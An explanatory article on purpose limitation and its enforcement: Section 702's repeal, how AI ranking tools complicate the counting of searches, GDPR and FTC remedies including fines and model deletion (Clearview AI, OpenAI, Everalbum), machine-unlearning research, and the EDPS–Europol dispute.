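Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, because Congress didn't renew it in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Surveillance continues because court approvals, which last up to a year, remain valid after the repeal, as do the rules attached to them. The current approval runs until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

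Congress may still act before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on November 20 that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the end of the year. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. He and other privacy advocates have long wanted agents to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages.

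The ruling that keeps the program going is still secret. According to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io summary of reporting by WIRED, the government's own documentation says it reviews such rulings for release within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13. Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, demanded an explanation by November 6. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that withholding the ruling breaks the law. On November 24, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued to obtain the ruling. Until it is released, the public can't tell how many searches the 2025 figures leave out, or whether the court tried to estimate the number.

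### What counts as a search in an AI system

The FBI's rules define a search as using one or more terms to retrieve information. That definition suits a search box but not software that picks people out on its own. An agent might ask an AI system which of the arms dealer's 300 contacts deserve attention. The system could read all 4,000 messages and put the American woman at the top of its list, even though nobody had typed her name. EPIC (2026) claims that the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on records it buys from data brokers.

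The insurer has the same problem with its ranking model. Suppose an investigator clicks once, the model scores all 1,000,000 members, and the screen shows the 100 highest. The investigator opens five files, one of them out of curiosity about a neighbor. The insurer could report almost any compliance rate it liked:

| What counts as one search | Number of searches | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
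| Each click | 1 | 0% |
| Each file opened | 5 | 80% |
| Each member shown on the list | 100 | 99% |
| Each member scored | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Counting opened files is the best way to catch an investigator who snoops, but it would miss a ranking that itself breaches a purpose limit. If the insurer had promised its members not to rank them, ranking a million of them with one click would break that promise to each one, even if the investigator opened no files. The insurer should log the ranking run, the names it displayed and the files the investigator opened, and report on each separately.

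It needs to settle these definitions before anyone uses the tool, because it can't recover records that the software never made. It should also apply them to every feature that lets a user single someone out, whatever the feature is called. An investigator who asks a chatbot which members on the list live on a particular street may be singling out the neighbor, just as users of the FBI's drop-down menu singled out Americans.

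## Fines, court orders and deletion

Suppose an auditor proves that the insurer trained a model to rank its members after promising them that it wouldn't. A regulator can fine the insurer, order it to stop, or in some cases order it to destroy the model. The members may be able to sue. The legislature can also legalize the ranking.

### What the fine totals contain

European regulators had imposed more than €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, about €1.2 billion of it in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts the British total since 2018 at only £65 million. These totals count fines imposed rather than money collected, and DLA Piper warns that some fines never become public and that many are reduced or overturned on appeal.

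Much of the European total in fines has little to do with purpose limitation. More than a quarter of it comes from three fines, on Meta (€1.2 billion), TikTok (€530 million) and Uber (€290 million), that mainly concerned sending data outside Europe. Even the share of fines that rest on Article 5 would be a poor measure of how much purpose limitation is enforced, because that article also covers fairness, accuracy, security and data minimization.

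In a few decisions, regulators have set fines for breaching purpose limitation. In 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the national tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of about 270,000 people, many of them only suspected of fraud. It set a separate fine for each violation, including €750,000, about a fifth of the total, for failing to define the list's purposes in advance. In the *Digi* case, the Hungarian regulator had imposed a fine of 100 million forints (about €290,000) over the forgotten test database.

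The largest American example is Twitter, which paid $150 million in 2022 for using phone numbers to target advertisements after collecting them to secure accounts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, often cannot fine a company for a first deception, but Twitter was already under an FTC order.

A public insurer might face no fine. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Germany generally exempts them.

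### Why 1.3% is not the chance of being caught

On average, only 1.3% of cases before the national authorities end in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day*, a January 2025 analysis of EDPB statistics. Noyb compared this with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that police in Spain issued in 2022, according to Decision Marketing's *Revealed*. But a data protection complaint may concern a company that did nothing wrong, whereas a speed camera measures the offense itself.

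The 1.3% figure says little about a company's chance of getting away with misuse. Two invented countries with the same rate show why:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fines | 13 | 13 |
| Fines per complaint | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Fines per breach | 13% | 0.13% |

People in country A notice most breaches and also complain about many lawful practices, while people in country B notice hardly any breaches. Secondary use inside an organization is probably closer to country B, since members will rarely find out that a model has ranked them.

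The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that 83% of the cross-border complaints that Ireland's regulator received ended in an "amicable resolution" (reported in Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*). Some of those complainants presumably got what they wanted. One fine can settle hundreds of complaints, and a regulator can open a case when nobody has complained.

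### A deterrence sum

Suppose a software firm with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion receives the insurer's claims to maintain a fraud model. It could secretly use them to improve another product and earn an extra €1 million. The GDPR caps fines for breaking Article 5 at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the firm risks at most €40 million. Assume that:

- the regulator has a 5% chance of learning about the misuse;
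- if it learns of it, it has a 50% chance of imposing a fine;
- a fine has a 60% chance of surviving appeal and being paid in full.

The chance that the firm pays is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5%. The expected cost of the maximum fine is 1.5% of €40 million, or €600,000, which is less than the firm gains. To deter a firm that cared only about money, the fine would have to exceed about €67 million, which the law doesn't allow.

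If the chance of discovery rose to 20%, the firm would pay 6% of the time, and a fine of about €17 million would be enough to deter it. Search logs and provenance records can therefore add as much deterrence as a large increase in fines. The calculation leaves out legal costs, lost customers and embarrassment to managers, all of which may matter more to the firm than the fine. The 5% is also a guess, because nobody can count undetected misuse.

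In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision fining their own company would push its decision makers toward more compliance. noyb asked for their opinions and did not measure what companies did after a fine.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a face recognition service that it sells mainly to police. Somebody who posted a wedding photo for friends may therefore appear in a police search. Italy's regulator found that Clearview had broken several rules, including the principle of purpose limitation.

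Campaign groups complained to authorities in five countries in May 2021, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The resulting fines, and a later Dutch one, have brought in little or nothing:

| Country | Fine | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £7.5 million (2022) | Still in dispute |
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No publicly known payment |
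| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million (2023) for ignoring the order | No publicly known payment |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | No publicly known payment |

The regulators also ordered Clearview to delete people's data. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that the company had not carried out Italy's deletion order by the spring of 2025, and that an Italian commissioner was seeking help from American authorities just to notify it of the decision.

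In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought Clearview's work for foreign police forces fell outside British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It decided only that the ICO had jurisdiction, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Two months later, Clearview got permission to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). That court does not appear to have ruled yet.

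Winning its case against Clearview AI may not help the ICO much. URM Consulting's *ICO’s Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* calls fines on companies with no British assets practically unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb instead filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who would have a personal reason to take it seriously because they might face arrest when visiting Europe.

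American plaintiffs have obtained more under an Illinois law on biometric data. A 2022 settlement barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies. In 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company, and their compensation now depends on how well it does.

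### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024, and announced it that December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls it the first GDPR fine on generative AI. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. It also faulted the company for not reporting a March 2023 data breach and ordered it to run a public information campaign. These findings mostly concern legal basis and transparency, not purpose limitation.

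In March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the decision that fined OpenAI €15 million, and on March 18, 2026, it annulled the whole decision. The court based its judgment on jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," the regulator in the country of a company's main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had made Ireland its base in February 2024, after the Italian investigation began but before the fine.

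The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules on training, but ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the regulator's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That seems right for the Italian regulator, but for other developers, whether such training was lawful remains as uncertain as it was in 2024.

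### The regulators' case for orders and guidance

Regulators argue that totals like these understate their work. John Edwards, then the British Information Commissioner, said in 2024 that the number and size of fines were a poor measure of impact, and that large fines could keep his office in litigation for years. The Clearview case, which began under his predecessor, is an example of such lengthy litigation.

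The Italian regulator's own dealings with OpenAI support him too. At the end of March 2023 it issued an emergency order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy. The service returned four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to training. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data. Neither change required a fine, and neither did the changes the ICO announced at ten AI developers in October 2026.

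Orders like these work well on companies that want to keep serving European users, but they had no effect on Clearview, which had little business in Europe to lose. Companies may also take a regulator's orders less seriously if it never fines anybody.

Many measures are also weaker than orders. Of 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022, 64% were reprimands, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023). A reprimand records that a company broke the law but does not itself require the company to change anything. Regulators that avoid fines can still be slow. In *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, noyb complains of three-year waits for decisions about illegal cookie banners, when the legal limit is six months.

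### Destroying models

If the insurer deletes the claims it misused but keeps the ranking model, it keeps most of the benefit. The FTC therefore began ordering companies to destroy models as well as data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first did this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

**Everalbum** ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied face recognition, kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. The 2021 settlement gave the company 90 days to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains the reasoning, which is that a model is a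 product of the data that trained it.

This was close to a purpose limitation case, but two later cases were less close. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy the models built on that data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its system wrongly flagged customers. In 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on such use and had to delete the photos and any models developed from them, and tell outside companies to delete theirs.

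The FTC relies largely on the company to check compliance. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records and seek penalties for a breach, but it does not routinely search a company's computers. Even an honest statement may be wrong, because a company's pipeline records can miss models that analysts trained on exported files.

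Deletion can also come too late to harm the company. Everalbum had already renamed itself Paravision, and it told reporters that its newest face recognition model used no photos from its app. The old photos may still have helped the company win customers and learn how to build the new model.

These orders became less likely after the change of administration in 2025. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures," though he said all options remained on the table (Hughes and Whitford 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its owner, Match Group. The agency had spent years investigating whether OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company. The settlement forbids the companies from misleading people about why they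 process data, but doesn't require them to pay anything or delete data. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside a year-old order banning the company Rytr from offering review-writing tools (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*). The order did not involve deletion, but its withdrawal shows that the agency's view of AI remedies can easily change with its membership. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 confirms that European regulators can order a model's deletion in a serious case, but no well-known European example matches Everalbum.

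### Removing data from a trained model

Destroying a whole model because of a few bad records can be wasteful. Unlearning instead changes the model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on given data. The surest method is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch, which can be expensive.

In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get an exact result. It requires planning before training:

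1. Split the data into separate parts, called shards, with each person in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model after each slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by a vote.
4. To remove a record, go back to the copy saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

If the insurer splits a million members into 20 shards, removing one member means retraining at most one model on 50,000 people. The saving shrinks quickly with more requests, because 50 members chosen at random fall into about 18 of the 20 shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues reported that their method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet.

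For purpose limitation, it might be better to give each source its own shards. If a court later ruled that the insurer should never have used the address register, the insurer could drop the models trained on it without retraining anything. However, a model that sees only one source cannot learn patterns that appear when sources are joined.

**Approximate methods** adjust the finished model instead. For a simple model whose training error has a single lowest point, the adjustment is

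*θ*<sub>new</sub> ≈ *θ* + *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*.

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *g* is the direction in which the removed record's error rises fastest, and *H* describes how the error on the remaining records curves. The formula estimates the weights that minimize the error on the remaining records. A large neural network has no single set of weights that does this, so developers often train it to do badly on the unwanted data and well on everything else. That may only keep the unwanted information out of the model's outputs without removing it from the weights.

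Tests on language models suggest that deletion methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) tried to remove a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the others. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Both studies tested recall of text or facts, so the percentages may not apply to a model that outputs fraud scores.

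Even perfect removal can expose a record to someone who has both versions of the model. Suppose 100 members have average monthly costs of €50. The insurer removes one member, and the average of the other 99 is €49. Anyone who knows both averages can calculate the missing member's costs:

100 × €50 − 99 × €49 = €149.

Martin Bertran and colleagues (2024) showed that a similar comparison can reconstruct deleted records from simple models such as linear regression. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues (2025) extracted more of the deleted text from a language model by using an earlier copy alongside a version retrained from scratch without that text. An order to unlearn data should therefore also cover old copies of the model.

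Unlearning suits a member who has a right to have her record removed. It is a poor remedy for the insurer's broken promise, because the insurer was not allowed to rank any members, and removing everyone's data would leave it with no model.

### Europol and the law that overtook an order

Europol may process personal data only about certain groups, such as suspects, victims and witnesses. It had kept large datasets from national police forces for years without establishing which group the people in them belonged to, so its files could include people with no link to any crime. On January 3, 2022, the EDPS gave Europol six months to classify each new dataset and a year to classify the old ones, and ordered it to delete whatever it had not classified by those deadlines. The violations concerned data minimization and storage limits more than purpose limitation.

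The EU's legislature amended Europol's regulation before the year was up. The new rules took effect on June 28, 2022, and Articles 74a and 74b let member states authorize Europol to keep processing datasets they had already sent (Wahl, 2023, *General Court*). Europol had argued that it needed more than six months to sort the data in complex investigations. That is plausible for the contents of a seized server. For future data, the legislature set a limit of 18 months, extendable to three years. Applying the change to data that Europol had already kept unlawfully is harder to defend.

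The EDPS sued in September 2022, arguing that the two articles legalized past processing retroactively and threatened its independence (Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*). The courts never reached that argument:

- In September 2023 the General Court dismissed the case because the articles did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal position.
- In May 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended letting the case proceed. Riehle (2025), in *AG*, summarizes his view that the EDPS's supervisory role called for a less restrictive reading of its right to sue.
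- On November 17, 2026, the Court of Justice rejected that advice and dismissed the appeal.

The court left open whether the 2022 amendments are lawful, as Alexandersson (2026) stresses in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, an article for a Swedish digital rights site. He objects that the EDPS's order had lost its effect, even if the EDPS had formally lost no powers. People in the files could try to challenge the use of their data themselves, but few will know that Europol has it.

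Companies have more recourse than the EDPS, which could not contest the law that overrode its decision. In February 2026 the same court held that a company can directly challenge a binding EDPB decision when a national regulator bases a decision against that company on it, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026).

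The order had some effect. The Advocate General's opinion in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) v European Parliament* notes that some of the contributions had been deleted. But Europol may soon gain further powers under another regulation, which the Commission proposed in June 2026. *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (Bellaert, 2026) criticizes the proposal for extending Europol's role without fixing its oversight.

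### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Who can start it | Speed | Does it undo the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator | Often years, longer with appeals | No |
| Regulator's order | A regulator, sometimes through a court | Weeks for ChatGPT and Grok | It stops further use if the company obeys |
| Court injunction | People, groups or states with a right to sue | Six weeks in the Medicaid case | It stops further sharing, but copies may survive |
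| Model deletion | A regulator, usually by settlement | 90 days after the Everalbum settlement | It removes the model, but not what people learned or did with it |
| Unlearning | The model's owner, perhaps under an order | Depends on the size of the model | It removes a record's influence if exact, and perhaps not if approximate |
| New law | The legislature | Under six months for Europol | It can make the use legal instead |

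A regulator would do best to order the insurer to stop using its ranking model immediately, since investigators may be using the list every day. The regulator can decide on a fine later. It should order deletion only after securing a copy of the model and its logs, because otherwise the insurer could destroy the evidence of what it did.

None of these remedies helps a member whom an investigator has already questioned because of her score. To help her, the regulator would have to order the insurer to reopen every case that began with the ranking and tell the members concerned. The insurer could do this only if its logs linked each case to the list that prompted it.
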